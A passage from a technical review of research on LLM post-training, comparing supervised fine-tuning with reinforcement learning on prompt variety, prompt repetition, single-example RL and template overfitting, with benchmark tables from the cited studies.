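| Varied math, short solutions | 17.0% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Varied math, long reasoning | 66.0% | 63.3% | 68.9% |

Practice in backtracking and checking seems to transfer from a single game to competition math and science, but training on the game made the model slightly worse at following instructions. The effect also depends on the model, since training on the game raised the AIME score of InternLM2.5-20B, a weaker model, only from 1.7% to 2.3%.

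### Does supervised fine-tuning memorize its prompts?

Many researchers hold that SFT memorizes its training data while RL learns something more general. The wording comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), which compared the two methods on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task. Only the gains from RL carried over when the rules changed. The RL runs started from a model that had already received some SFT, which the study found necessary to stabilize the format of the answers.

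Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, suspected that the training prompts were limiting generalization. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them. The training set had 3,981 positions from six-by-six boards with one box, each paired with a correct move. Every training prompt used the names Up, Down, Left and Right for the moves. Three of the tests replaced these names with letters (A to D), digits (1 to 4) or a mixed set (*, &, 1 and M). Both models solved over 90% of puzzles with the original names and none with the new ones.

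To find out why, Lin and colleagues ran a control called "Fake", in which the prompt tells the model to answer in digits but the scoring program accepts only the original words. A model can therefore succeed only by ignoring that instruction. Qwen scored 93% and Llama 90%, so they could still solve the puzzle but no longer acted on the line that named the moves. Early in training they had mostly used the new names when asked, but they did so less as training continued.

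The mixture account predicts this, since a policy that reads the names and one that always writes "Up" get the same score if the names never change in training.

To remedy this, Lin and colleagues drew four random words for each training example and stated in the prompt which move each word stood for. Both models then solved an average of 88% of the puzzles with new names, and their Fake scores fell to zero. Penalizing the model for diverging from its original version helped less.

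They reran all the tests with written-out reasoning in the training answers. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved, with Qwen's score before the slash and Llama's after it. "Varied" means the names of the moves changed from example to example.

| Sokoban training | Original names | Letters | Digits | Mixed symbols | Larger board | Two boxes | Larger board, two boxes | Fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
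| SFT, answers only | 98 / 92 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 64 / 53 | 35 / 30 | 19 / 8 | 93 / 90 |
| SFT, answers only, varied | 91 / 91 | 92 / 89 | 89 / 91 | 84 / 85 | 53 / 47 | 33 / 18 | 9 / 12 | 0 / 0 |
| SFT, reasoning | 100 / 99 | 73 / 32 | 80 / 43 | 22 / 21 | 53 / 60 | 57 / 58 | 28 / 24 | 3 / 32 |
| SFT, reasoning, varied | 100 / 99 | 97 / 95 | 98 / 95 | 100 / 99 | 74 / 67 | 58 / 58 | 40 / 30 | 0 / 0 |
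| RL after brief SFT | 90 / 43 | 76 / 18 | 69 / 28 | 55 / 10 | 34 / 18 | 36 / 5 | 10 / 2 | 0 / 0 |

Varied names did not help with harder puzzles, where most scores fell. Reasoning helped with two boxes, but the models were still unreliable when the names changed. Combining varied names with reasoning gave the best or tied for the best score in every column except Fake, where a high score is a bad sign.

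The second task was General Points, the card game from the 2025 study. The player must combine four cards to make 24, and in the training prompts the jack, queen and king always counted as 10. The tests gave these cards other values, used numbers from 14 to 19, or dealt five cards. For the varied version, Lin and colleagues trained on several sets of values, such as 8 for all three cards or 7, 8 and 9.

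| General Points training | Face cards 10 | All 5 | All 7 | All 12 | 11, 12, 13 | Numbers 14–19 | Five cards | Fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 61 / 71 | 23 / 0 | 25 / 0 | 7 / 0 | 6 / 0 | 2 / 2 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 68 |
| SFT, answers only, varied | 78 / 82 | 71 / 64 | 70 / 72 | 9 / 10 | 7 / 6 | 3 / 4 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| SFT, reasoning | 95 / 96 | 90 / 91 | 90 / 93 | 85 / 83 | 86 / 86 | 80 / 80 | 26 / 18 | 0 / 0 |
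| SFT, reasoning, varied | 96 / 97 | 93 / 93 | 93 / 93 | 90 / 90 | 89 / 89 | 84 / 82 | 29 / 23 | 0 / 0 |
| RL after brief SFT | 93 / 92 | 80 / 87 | 87 / 83 | 82 / 72 | 80 / 76 | 69 / 65 | 22 / 37 | 5 / 0 |

From these numbers, we can roughly estimate how much of the gap between SFT and RL comes from fixed prompts. With Qwen on Sokoban, varying the names closed the whole gap on the renamed tests. In General Points, varying the values closed about four-fifths of the gap when the face cards counted as 5 or 7, but almost none when they counted as 11 or more, which introduced numbers the models had not practiced with. Reasoning closed the gap there, even with fixed prompts. The RL models also wrote out their reasoning, so comparing them with SFT on bare answers does not separate the effect of the training method from the effect of reasoning.

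There are three reasons to be cautious about the comparison with RL. Lin and colleagues chose each method's best checkpoint by its score on these same tests, which inflates the results for all the methods. The RL run with Llama solved only 43% of the ordinary Sokoban puzzles, so it was a weak baseline. The reasoning in the SFT data came from Qwen3-8B after RL on the same tasks, so the results show that SFT can transfer what a model learned through RL, but not that a model could have learned it through SFT alone.

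### The same prompts with different answers

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, held prompt variety constant by using the same pool of 17,391 math problems for SFT and RL. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on twelve benchmarks outside mathematics, including science, planning and common sense. RL raised the average score on these benchmarks from 33.8 to 43.8.

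For SFT, the researchers used one correct answer to each problem, where they could get one. The answers came either from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, or from the model they had just trained with RL. Both versions did about as well as RL on math but worse on the other benchmarks. RL had used eight answers to every problem, so the researchers built larger SFT sets to match. Adding more correct answers, for a total of 39,623, nearly closed the gap. Adding 98,641 wrong answers then brought the total up to RL's and, surprisingly, improved the results further. The researchers suggest that wrong answers still contain useful steps.

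| Source of SFT answers | One correct answer per problem | As many answers as RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% RL-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |

With equal numbers, SFT on the RL-trained model's answers fell 0.1 points short of RL, while SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers fell 7.1 points short. The problems were the same, so prompt variety cannot explain this difference, and the source of the answers explains nearly all of it. But the size of the effect varies by model. When Hou and colleagues repeated the matched comparison with Qwen3-8B-Base, SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers fell only 2.8 points short of RL. They did not repeat runs with different random seeds.

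Part of the gap may also come from the format of the answers. After SFT on single answers from Qwen3-14B, the model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, where guessing would give about 10%. A score that low suggests the scoring program could not find the model's answers. Without MMLU-Pro and its variant MMLU-Pro+, RL's lead over this model shrinks from 8.9 points to 3.0, and its lead over SFT on the RL-trained model's answers from 5.1 to 1.6. Hou and colleagues do not give separate scores for the larger SFT sets, so the same check isn't possible for those.

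Hou and colleagues also tested whether the larger sets helped only because training lasted longer. With computation held fixed, repeating fewer answers gave worse results than using more distinct ones. That seems to contradict Ren and colleagues, but a single pass covered only 20,000 examples in their study, compared with 138,000 in this one, so their run may have stopped too early. Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit to rare solution methods. When they removed these from the training answers, the model's correct uses of rare methods on MMLU-Pro fell from 108 to 40.

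*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also offers an explanation based on data, for models that handle images as well as text. According to Hou and colleagues, it attributes part of RL's advantage to an implicit filter for problems of medium difficulty, like the one in GRPO. The study's remedy is to filter the SFT data too.

### Varied solutions as preparation for RL

Most developers use SFT and then RL, so SFT data also affects what RL can learn. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) studied how varied the solutions in that data are. A program labeled each step of a solution as, for example, a computation, a check or a return to an earlier point, and summarized the sequence of labels as a list of numbers. The researchers chose two sets of equal size from one pool of solutions, one with summaries that were far apart and one with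 summaries that were close together. They fine-tuned a model on each set, then gave both models the same RL.

In experiments with OLMo3-7B and a large collection of puzzle environments, training on varied solutions raised the share of problems solved within eight attempts by 16.9 percentage points on environments that were absent from SFT but present in RL. Selecting varied solutions also helped when a single model had written all of them, improving results by 3.4 to 6.2 points across ten math competitions.

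The method selects answers, but it can also change the prompts, because the two sets need not keep solutions to the same problems. In one pair of 50,000-row sets, 5,910 prompts had at least two solutions in the varied set, compared with 10,482 in the similar set. The similar set is also an artificially narrow baseline that no developer would choose. The advantage over random selection and other methods of choosing data was 1% to 11% of the average score.

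A stricter comparison used the same prompts throughout and gave each one twelve solutions, either from twelve different models or all from one. After fine-tuning on these solutions and then RL on a set of logic puzzles, a small Qwen model solved 35.2% of 125 test puzzles within 64 attempts when the solutions came from twelve models and 28.0% when they came from one, a difference of nine puzzles. With RL alone, it solved 12.8%. The twelve models also differ in skill, so variety may not be the only cause.

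Zhang, Wu and Li also varied both the prompts and the models that wrote the solutions in the same experiment. With the number of solutions fixed, using twelve models instead of one raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score after RL by about 18 points. Increasing the number of puzzle environments from 16 to 399 raised it by at most 6.4 points, and by less than half a point when twelve models had written the solutions. The RL stage used puzzles from the same suite as the test, which may have made up for a lack of variety in the earlier prompts.

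One possible explanation is that training on varied solutions leaves the model with more problems that it solves only some of the time, which are the ones GRPO can learn from. Before RL, two models attempted 64 math problems eight times each. The model trained on varied solutions got a mix of right and wrong answers on 35 problems, compared with 30 for the model trained on similar solutions. This five-problem difference comes from one run of each.

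## How few distinct prompts can reinforcement learning use, and how often can they repeat?

RL can raise a model's math scores with a single training problem, and it can usually reuse prompts more often than supervised training can. Both depend heavily on what the model learned before RL.

### Training on one problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with GRPO on 1,209 math problems for 500 steps and recorded how often it solved each problem in each pass. They then ranked the problems by how much that success rate varied over the run, picked single problems from the ranking, and trained the original model on each one separately.

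The top-ranked problem asks how fast the wind must blow to put a given pressure on a sail. Solving it takes some algebra and then the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.699. The dataset's answer, 12.8, is slightly off. The untrained model usually got the algebra right. Of 128 sampled answers, 57.8% were 12.7 and 6.3% were 12.8.

Wang and colleagues copied the problem until it filled a batch of 128 rows. The model generated a group of eight answers to each copy, so every step used 1,024 rollouts. The copies help at the start because GRPO gets no training signal about the task from a group of eight wrong answers. If each rollout has a 6.3% chance of a reward, 59% of groups receive no reward. Most of the early steps would therefore provide no such signal if they used one group each, but about 52 groups in a batch of 128 receive at least one reward.

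The best single problem was a geometry question ranked thirteenth. Training on it raised the model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average over six math benchmarks from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on all 1,209 problems raised the scores to 73.6% and 35.9%, and training on just the geometry and sail problems raised them to 74.8% and 36.6%.

Wang and colleagues trained on fourteen problems one at a time, and twelve of them raised the MATH500 score by 28 points or more. Of the other two, one had a wrong answer in the dataset and raised the score by 18 points, and the model almost never solved the other, which raised it by 9. The problem's subject hardly mattered, since training on the geometry question raised the algebra score from 37.1% to 89.5%. Training on that question also raised the score on a set of easy school science questions from 48.0%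 to 55.8%, while training on all 1,209 problems lowered it to 42.2%.

The model was already solving its one training problem almost every time before step 100, yet its test scores kept rising. The six-benchmark average rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540 with the sail problem, and 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 with the geometry problem. The model's occasional mistakes left some room for learning. If it is right 99% of the time, about ten of the 128 groups in each step still contain a mistake. The training objective also included an entropy term, which favors less predictable answers. Without it, test scores improved little after step 150.

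After about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million rollouts, the answers to the sail problem turned into long strings of unrelated words in several languages, with the correct calculation mixed in. The model still wrote normal solutions to test problems and scored 74% on MATH500. The scoring program checks only the final answer, so the surrounding nonsense doesn't lower the reward, and the entropy term probably encourages it.

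### How much of the gain comes from the reward?

Some of the base model's failures had little to do with mathematics. On one test problem, it repeated the word "Highlight" and never reached an answer. Any training that gets the model to finish and put its answer where the scoring program reads it will raise its score. Wang and colleagues suggest that correcting the format in this way may account for most of the gain from training on some of the single problems, and for a similarly large part of the gain from training on the full set.

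They also changed the training objective and the answer that earned a reward, using the sail problem throughout.

| Training on the sail problem | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| Entropy term only, no reward | 63.4% | 8.8% |
| Reward for 929725, which the model never answers | 64.4% | 9.6% |
| Reward for 4, a mistake the model sometimes makes | 57.0% | 9.2% |
| Reward for 12.8, no entropy term | 70.8% | 15.0% |
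| Reward for 12.8, with entropy term | 74.8% | 17.5% |

The entropy term alone produced 27 of the 39 points gained on MATH500, without any information about which answers were right. On the harder AIME problems it added only about 2 points, and rewarding the answer 12.8 accounted for most of the gain. But AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the difference between 8.8% and 17.5% is fewer than three problems. Both columns also show each run at the checkpoint with its best test score, which inflates the scores somewhat.

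*Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 study by Shao and colleagues, found that Qwen2.5 models improve in RL even when the rewards are random, while Llama and OLMo models do not. In *Prompt Replay*, Baroian and Berger (2026) suspected the same effect when Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, trained on the same 32 prompts at every step, did as well as or better than it did when trained on a set of 13,000 prompts. They judged their earlier experiments on this model invalid, used other models for their main results, and warned researchers not to rely on Qwen2.5-Math alone when testing GRPO methods.

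The 32-prompt run used correct rewards, so it doesn't prove that the gains were spurious. It does show that we can't use this model to determine whether 13,000 prompts are better than 32, and that results from other models are more informative.

### Which models can learn from a few prompts?

Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment on three other models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average over the six benchmarks rose from 22.4% to 40.2% after training on one problem, 42.5% with four, and 42.8% with the full set of 1,209. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 17.5% to 19.0% with one problem and 19.8% with the full set. The two results were close mainly because neither helped much. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had already learned to write long solutions, so it had less to gain from fixing its format. One problem added 6.9 points, sixteen added 10.5, and the full set added more than either.

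In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared training sets of 8 to 2,048 prompts in mathematics, science and graph puzzles. For each model, they kept only prompts that it solved at least once but not every time in sixteen attempts, then sampled from these at random across difficulty levels. Their results therefore don't depend on finding one unusually good problem.

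The table shows the results with eight prompts. Training reward "levels off" at the step where it first reaches 99% of its maximum. The gains are the percentage points added by that step, and the in-domain gain is an average over two benchmarks.

| Model | Training prompts | Step where reward levels off | Gain in domain | Gain in another domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Math | 302 | 24.2 | 10.5 (science) |
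| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Math | 170 | 22.4 | 7.0 (science) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Math | 55 | 9.8 | 3.9 (science) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Graph puzzles | 150 | 14.1 | 21.0 (MATH500) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Graph puzzles | 29 | 6.0 | 9.1 (MATH500) |

The Llama models reached their maximum training reward sooner and gained less on the tests. In math and science, the Qwen models did about equally well in their own domain with any number of prompts, while Llama needed at least 512 prompts to generalize well. On graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data, the number of prompts mattered for Qwen too.

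The gains aren't fully comparable, because the Llama models were already instruction-tuned and probably had less to learn about format. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 21-point gain on MATH500 also seems to come more from eliciting existing ability than from learning, since eight graph puzzles can hardly teach competition mathematics.

After Llama was trained on eight math problems, Rahman and colleagues had another language model judge whether the reasoning in its correct answers supported the final answer. Llama's reasoning did so much less often than Qwen's. Llama had apparently memorized many of the answers and attached reasoning that didn't lead to them. Its answers to the training problems stayed more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety was not the cause.

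Before RL, the researchers then trained the base version of the 3-billion-parameter Llama on 52 billion more tokens of mathematical text and fine-tuned it on 43,500 math prompts whose answers included written-out reasoning. RL on eight problems now improved its test scores substantially. Without the extra mathematical text, the gains were modest. RL failed when the model got the extra text but the fine-tuning answers left out the reasoning. Llama can therefore learn from eight prompts in RL, but only after supervised training on thousands of others.

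Models that learned from few prompts also tolerated wrong labels better. In runs with 2,048 prompts, the researchers replaced some of the correct answers with the model's most common mistake. Qwen models kept their gains in math and science with up to 70% of the answers replaced. Llama got worse in math and science when 50% were replaced, as did Qwen on graph puzzles.

### Two prompts against 1,209

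Pang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Variance*, looked for the best pair of prompts for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They chose one that the model solved in about one of eight attempts and one that it solved in about seven of eight. In a group of eight, GRPO gives a lone success an advantage of +2.65 and a lone failure −2.65, so it strongly reinforces a rare success on the hard prompt and penalizes a rare mistake on the easy one just as strongly. They trained on this pair with Weighted GRPO, a variant that sets a separate penalty for wrong answers, and compared the result with ordinary GRPO on the two prompts ranked highest by Wang and colleagues' method.

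| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 64 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 37.6% | 45.8% | 94.3% |
| Two top-ranked prompts | 3.6% | 41.3% | 67.5% | 95.4% |
| One hard, one easy prompt | 5.1% | 41.6% | 65.6% | 95.5% |
| 1,209 prompts | 10.4% | 43.6% | 76.2% | 93.1% |

With one attempt per problem, training on the full set was clearly better. It doubled the AIME score, while training on the two top-ranked prompts lowered it and training on the hard-and-easy pair barely changed it. On MATH500, the hard-and-easy pair scored higher than the full set from four attempts on, but at 64 attempts the untrained model also beat the full set. Two prompts are enough when a user can check dozens of answers and keep a correct one, but not when the first answer must be right.

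The benefit of the weighting is doubtful. For right-or-wrong scores, GRPO's normalization cancels it almost exactly, as Pang and colleagues' formulas show. Yet after training on the same two prompts, the weighted version scored 65.6% on MATH500 with one attempt, and ordinary GRPO scored 58.3%. If the methods are nearly equivalent, much of that gap may be variation between runs, as could differences of a few points elsewhere in the table.

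Wang and colleagues had found a much smaller gap on the same model. Training on just the sail and geometry problems gave an average of 41.3% over six benchmarks, against 42.8% for the full set. The two studies may differ because of the choice of prompts or the length of training. Wang and colleagues trained for up to 2,000 steps and reported the best checkpoint, while Pang and colleagues trained for at most 500.

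### How many passes before performance suffers?

Developers usually have more than two prompts but fewer than they would like, so they need to know how often they can reuse a set. To test this, Tan and colleagues drew subsets of different sizes from their math problems, keeping the mix of difficulty the same. They repeated each subset until every run had processed the same total number of prompts, counting repeats. The reuse factor is the number of times each distinct prompt was used in training.

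Scores on 500 held-out problems did not drop significantly up to a reuse factor of 25. The model was clearly overfitting at 100, so the harm begins somewhere between 25 and 100.

Suppose the budget is 50,000 passes, with 512 prompts per step, as in Tan and colleagues' runs, and eight rollouts per pass.

| Reuse factor | Distinct prompts | Rollouts per prompt | Steps to go through the set once |
|---|---|---|---|
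| 1 | 50,000 | 8 | 98 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 40 | 20 |
| 25 | 2,000 | 200 | 4 |
| 100 | 500 | 800 | 1 |

Every row takes about 98 steps and 400,000 rollouts, so reusing problems saves the work of collecting more but doesn't reduce computation. The finding means that, on this budget, 2,000 problems would do about as well as 50,000, but 500 would not.

It is less clear which models this applies to, because Tan and colleagues tested a base and an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 without giving the size of either in the text. Other parts of the study cover models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and a limit found at one size may not hold at another. All the prompts were math problems, so the test doesn't show what would happen if new kinds of task replaced the repeats.

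Two differences help reconcile a limit below 100 passes with the sail problem, which went through training about 179,000 times before the answers to it became garbled. First, 128 of those passes happened in every step, where they act more like one prompt with 1,024 rollouts than like separate repeats. Second, the studies made different comparisons. Wang and colleagues showed that training on one problem can match training on 1,209, but they used a model that gains a good deal without any reward. Tan and colleagues compared small sets with larger ones on new problems from the same collection, which is a more sensitive test of overfitting.

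In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) instead let the total amount of training grow with the number of passes. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch, fine-tuned it on 100,000 math examples, and then ran RL on another 100,000 for up to 32 passes, using PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO. Accuracy peaked at around 8 to 16 passes and then stayed level, although in their summary they say it saturated at 4 to 8.

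The share of problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts fell sharply after four passes. Further repetition therefore made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve but reduced the number it could solve at all. The share also fell as the number of distinct examples grew. Training on the two largest datasets, of 350,000 and 400,000 examples, made the model's answers too long for its context window, and accuracy collapsed. Qi and colleagues saw no such collapse when they repeated 100,000 examples.

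Repetition can also be selective. Baroian and Berger's method, Prompt Replay, keeps a buffer of prompts that the model solves between 25% and 75% of the time and reuses them, starting with those closest to 50%. This is meant to use fewer rollouts on prompts where every answer gets the same score. Reused prompts could make up at most three-quarters of each batch. Ten steps had to pass before a prompt could be reused, and each prompt could be reused at most fifteen times.

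Researchers tested a method that reuses prompts, training Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B on 13,000 math problems and Qwen3-8B on a harder set of 53,000. Accuracy at first rose faster than in ordinary training, but then it leveled off and the ordinary runs caught up. In two of the three comparisons, the researchers continued ordinary training for longer, and its accuracy leveled off about two percentage points higher. They suspect that their method leveled off lower because it reused prompts too aggressively, but they did not repeat the runs with different random seeds.

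Fifteen reuses is well under the 25 passes that did no harm in Tan and colleagues' test. The results may differ because Tan and colleagues repeated every prompt equally often, which left the prompt distribution within a subset unchanged. Prompt Replay gives extra weight to prompts of medium difficulty, so the model trains less on the others.

### A hundred problems and a fixed number of steps

When the number of training steps is fixed, a larger dataset means each prompt repeats fewer times. In *Learning from Less*, Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on sets of 100, 200 and 500 generated problems about counting, graphs and positions on a grid. They rated each problem's difficulty by how many of ten other language models solved it. "Easy" sets contained only problems that at least two-thirds of those models solved, and "mixed" sets contained about equal numbers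 of easy, medium and hard problems.

| Training set | Before training | 100 problems | 200 problems | 500 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, easy | 31.3% | 21.9% | 40.0% | 44.2% |
| Counting, mixed | 31.3% | 44.2% | 43.4% | 35.5% |
| Graphs, easy | 29.4% | 33.3% | 32.9% | 36.5% |
| Graphs, mixed | 29.4% | 29.1% | 32.7% | 34.0% |
| Grid positions, easy | 26.1% | 49.9% | 56.7% | 53.1% |
| Grid positions, mixed | 26.1% | 56.6% | 54.3% | 55.7% |

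On counting, training on 100 problems of mixed difficulty matched training on 500 easy ones, with both reaching 44.2%, so Bauer and colleagues report that mixed difficulty can be up to five times as sample-efficient. This figure is weakly supported because it comes from one run of each kind, and the run on 100 easy counting problems became unstable partway through and ended below the untrained model. The test problems were also of mixed difficulty, so the mixed training sets resembled them more closely. The easy and mixed sets differed in other ways, such as the number of steps a problem required.

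Graph problems showed the opposite pattern, with sets of easy problems giving better results at every size. Hard graph problems have long descriptions and need long answers, and the model often ran out of tokens before giving an answer the program could read. The model was penalized for these attempts and learned little about graphs from them.

Training on 500 mixed counting problems gave a worse result than training on 100, but the added variety may not have been the cause. Each of the 500 problems received a fifth as many passes, and scores on held-out training problems were still rising when the run stopped, so longer training might have reversed the order.

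### Copies in a file and passes through it

The released dataset for DAPO, an open RL recipe that ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in 2025, contains about 17,000 distinct math problems, each appearing 100 times. This duplication doesn't change the prompt distribution, so one pass through the file is equivalent to 100 passes through a file with one copy of each problem. Overfitting depends on how many rows a run draws. A run of 200 steps with 512 prompts per step draws 102,400 rows, so its reuse factor, the average number of times it draws each problem, is about six.

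Repeated passes through the short file use every prompt once before repeating any, while a shuffled long file can put two copies of a prompt in the same batch. A batch of 512 would contain about seven such pairs. GRPO treats each pair as two separate groups of rollouts for the same problem, which does no obvious harm.

Copies can still distort epoch counts and validation scores. One reported "epoch" on the long file is 100 passes through the problems, so a rule such as "stop after three epochs" allows 300 passes. If a developer sets aside a random 1% of the rows for validation, practically every validation problem will also appear in the training rows, so the validation score cannot reveal overfitting. Removing the copies before splitting the data prevents both errors. Copies change the prompt distribution only when some prompts have more of them than others.

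### Why repetition does more harm in supervised training

The habit of removing duplicates comes largely from pretraining, where repeated text leads models to memorize passages. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), Hernandez and colleagues found that repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times could reduce an 800-million-parameter model's performance to that of a model half its size. But in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to four passes through the same text were nearly as good as new text.

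Qi and colleagues found a similarly low limit for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in EvoLM, where they also varied the number of SFT passes from 1 to 32. Math scores leveled off at about eight passes, while scores on code, logic, tables and common-sense questions peaked at two to four passes and then declined. In RL, by the researchers' main account, scores on both groups of tasks rose until at least the eighth pass. The SFT limit isn't universal, since Ren and colleagues got better results from eight passes through a few long math solutions than from one pass through many.

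Repeated text may also matter less than a narrow range of content. In *Benchmark Shadows*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 0.6-billion-parameter model using, for the first half of training, a random 10% of the samples, each repeated ten times. They then computed a statistic of the network's weight matrices that usually falls within a certain range in well-trained models. After 20,000 steps, during the repetition, 79.9% of the matrices were in that range, compared with 81.7% for a model trained on varied data. Changing only the learning-rate schedule had a much larger effect, lowering the share to 57.6%. The statistic measures the network's structure, not its performance. From a separate case study of repeated prompts, Zou and colleagues conclude that such surface repetition does not shift training the way concentrating on similar content does.

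RL can tolerate more repetition because only the prompt repeats. In SFT, every pass pushes the model toward the same sequence of words. Suppose a model already solves a problem 99% of the time but words its solutions in so many different ways that the solution in the dataset has a probability of one in a billion. SFT will keep raising the probability of that exact wording long after the model has learned the mathematics. RL gives every correct solution the same reward, so it only has to correct the 1% of attempts that fail. Once every rollout in a group is correct, the reward has no further effect on the model.

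The model also writes new answers on every pass, and these change as it learns. For this reason, Prompt Replay stores prompts without their answers. Baroian and Berger note that replaying old answers trains the current model on the behavior of an earlier, weaker version of itself.

Rewards also carry less information than written solutions. Eight right-or-wrong scores amount to at most eight bits, which is far too few to specify a page of reasoning but can be enough to teach a short final answer. Wang and colleagues' model learned to answer 12.8 to a problem whose correct answer rounds to 12.7, and Llama apparently memorized answers to most of its eight training problems within 55 steps. Fresh rollouts keep a model from memorizing someone else's solution word for word, but a scoring program that checks only the last line gives the same reward whether the model solved the problem or remembered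 the answer.

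## Does reinforcement learning overfit to the wording and template of its prompts?

A training set can contain thousands of different problems but present them all in the same template. Lin and colleagues found, using Sokoban puzzles, that supervised models can learn to ignore a line of the prompt that never changes. RL-trained models show a similar weakness, though their performance usually drops less.

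### Defining and measuring prompt overfitting

*Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (Aissi, Romac and colleagues, 2024) calls this weakness prompt overfitting. Let $R(\pi,P)$ be the average reward of policy $\pi$ when its prompts use template $P$. A policy trained on template $P_i$ overfits if $R(\pi,P_i)$ is significantly higher than $R(\pi,P_j)$ for some other template $P_j$. Both templates must carry the same information, meaning a perfect policy could earn equal reward with either. The definition uses only scores from after training, so it would also cover a model that handled $P_j$ badly from the start. Researchers also need scores from before training to tell whether RL caused the difference.

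Aissi and colleagues trained small language models with PPO in two text environments. In BabyAI-Text, the model moves through a grid with six commands, such as "turn left" and "pick up", to reach a named object. In TWC-Medium, it tidies a room by choosing from a list of actions, such as taking a clean mug from the dining table. The researchers computed the probability the model gave to each allowed action, adjusted for length, and used these probabilities as the policy. Because the model didn't write its answer freely, it could not lose reward by using the wrong format, so a lower score under a new template meant that it chose worse actions.

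The researchers wrote four prompt templates. The first put the possible actions, goal, observation and inventory on labeled lines, the second changed the order of those lines, the third wrapped each part in tags, and the fourth put everything in a paragraph of prose. For testing, they held out a fifth template with new labels, a new order and some added context. Each training run lasted 500,000 steps and was repeated with five random seeds.

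Before training, two Flan-T5 models, with 78 million and 780 million parameters, succeeded in at most 45% of household tasks. After training on the labeled lines alone, they succeeded in more than 90% of them in that template. Switching templates lowered success by more than 30% in the worst cases, which were the prose paragraph in the household tasks and the tags in the grid. A larger model, Llama 7B, succeeded in 90% of household tasks in its training template and in 72% to 79% in the other three.

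### Teaching a model that two templates mean the same thing

To look for the cause, Aissi and colleagues compared the models' internal representations, the lists of numbers that a network computes from a prompt. The cosine similarity was about 0.99 between different situations in the same template, but only 0.37 to 0.55, depending on the model, between the same situation in different templates. The representations reflected the template far more than the situation. The figures were almost identical before training, so RL did not create this pattern. Training on all four templates raised success but didn't remove the pattern.

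Their remedy was a contrastive loss, an extra term in the training objective that penalizes the model by

$$\max\big(0,\;d_{\text{same}}-d_{\text{other}}+1\big).$$

Here $d_{\text{same}}$ is the squared distance between the representations of one situation in two templates, and $d_{\text{other}}$ is the squared distance between the representations of two different situations in one template. The penalty is zero once $d_{\text{same}}$ is at least 1 less than $d_{\text{other}}$. The model still earned rewards only in the labeled-lines template, but the contrastive loss used all four templates.

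The table shows success in the household tasks, first averaged over the four templates and then in the held-out fifth.

| Training | 78M model, four templates | 78M model, fifth template | 780M model, four templates | 780M model, fifth template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | not tested | 38% | not tested |
| RL on one template | 80% | not tested | 83% | not tested |
| RL on four templates | 88% | 77% | 87% | 80% |
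| RL on one template, with contrastive loss | 94% | 92% | 89% | 86% |

Even the models that overfit did far better across the four templates than they had before training, so most of what they learned carried over to new wording. It is less clear whether training on four templates helped with a fifth. Models trained on one template scored over 90% on it, so their four-template averages of 80% and 83% imply averages of at most about 77% and 81% on the other three. Models trained on all four scored about the same on the fifth, at 77% and 80%. The comparison is rough because the unseen templates differ, and the fifth may be harder than the others.

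The contrastive loss did better on the fifth template, including with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, which scored 76% with it and 66% without it. It also helped the model learn about its environment. Accuracy on questions about how many objects were in a place rose from 9% before training to 52%, compared with 25% after RL on four templates. In the grid environment, however, the 780-million-parameter model averaged 82% with the contrastive loss and 85% with RL on four templates. The step limit may also have put training on four templates at a disadvantage, since each template got only about a quarter of the practice.

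### Thirteen templates for the same math problems

Lu and colleagues applied varied templates to mathematical reasoning. Their method, PrAg-PO, picks a template at random for each of 8,523 competition problems and uses it for all eight of that problem's rollouts, so GRPO only compares answers written under the same instructions. Some templates ask for free-form reasoning, some begin the answer with "Let's think step by step", and others require tags around the reasoning or a separate section that checks the work. Two of the three models trained on 13 templates. For the third, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the researchers removed the templates that asked for checking, which had slightly lowered its accuracy, and expanded the pool to 35 with help from a language model.

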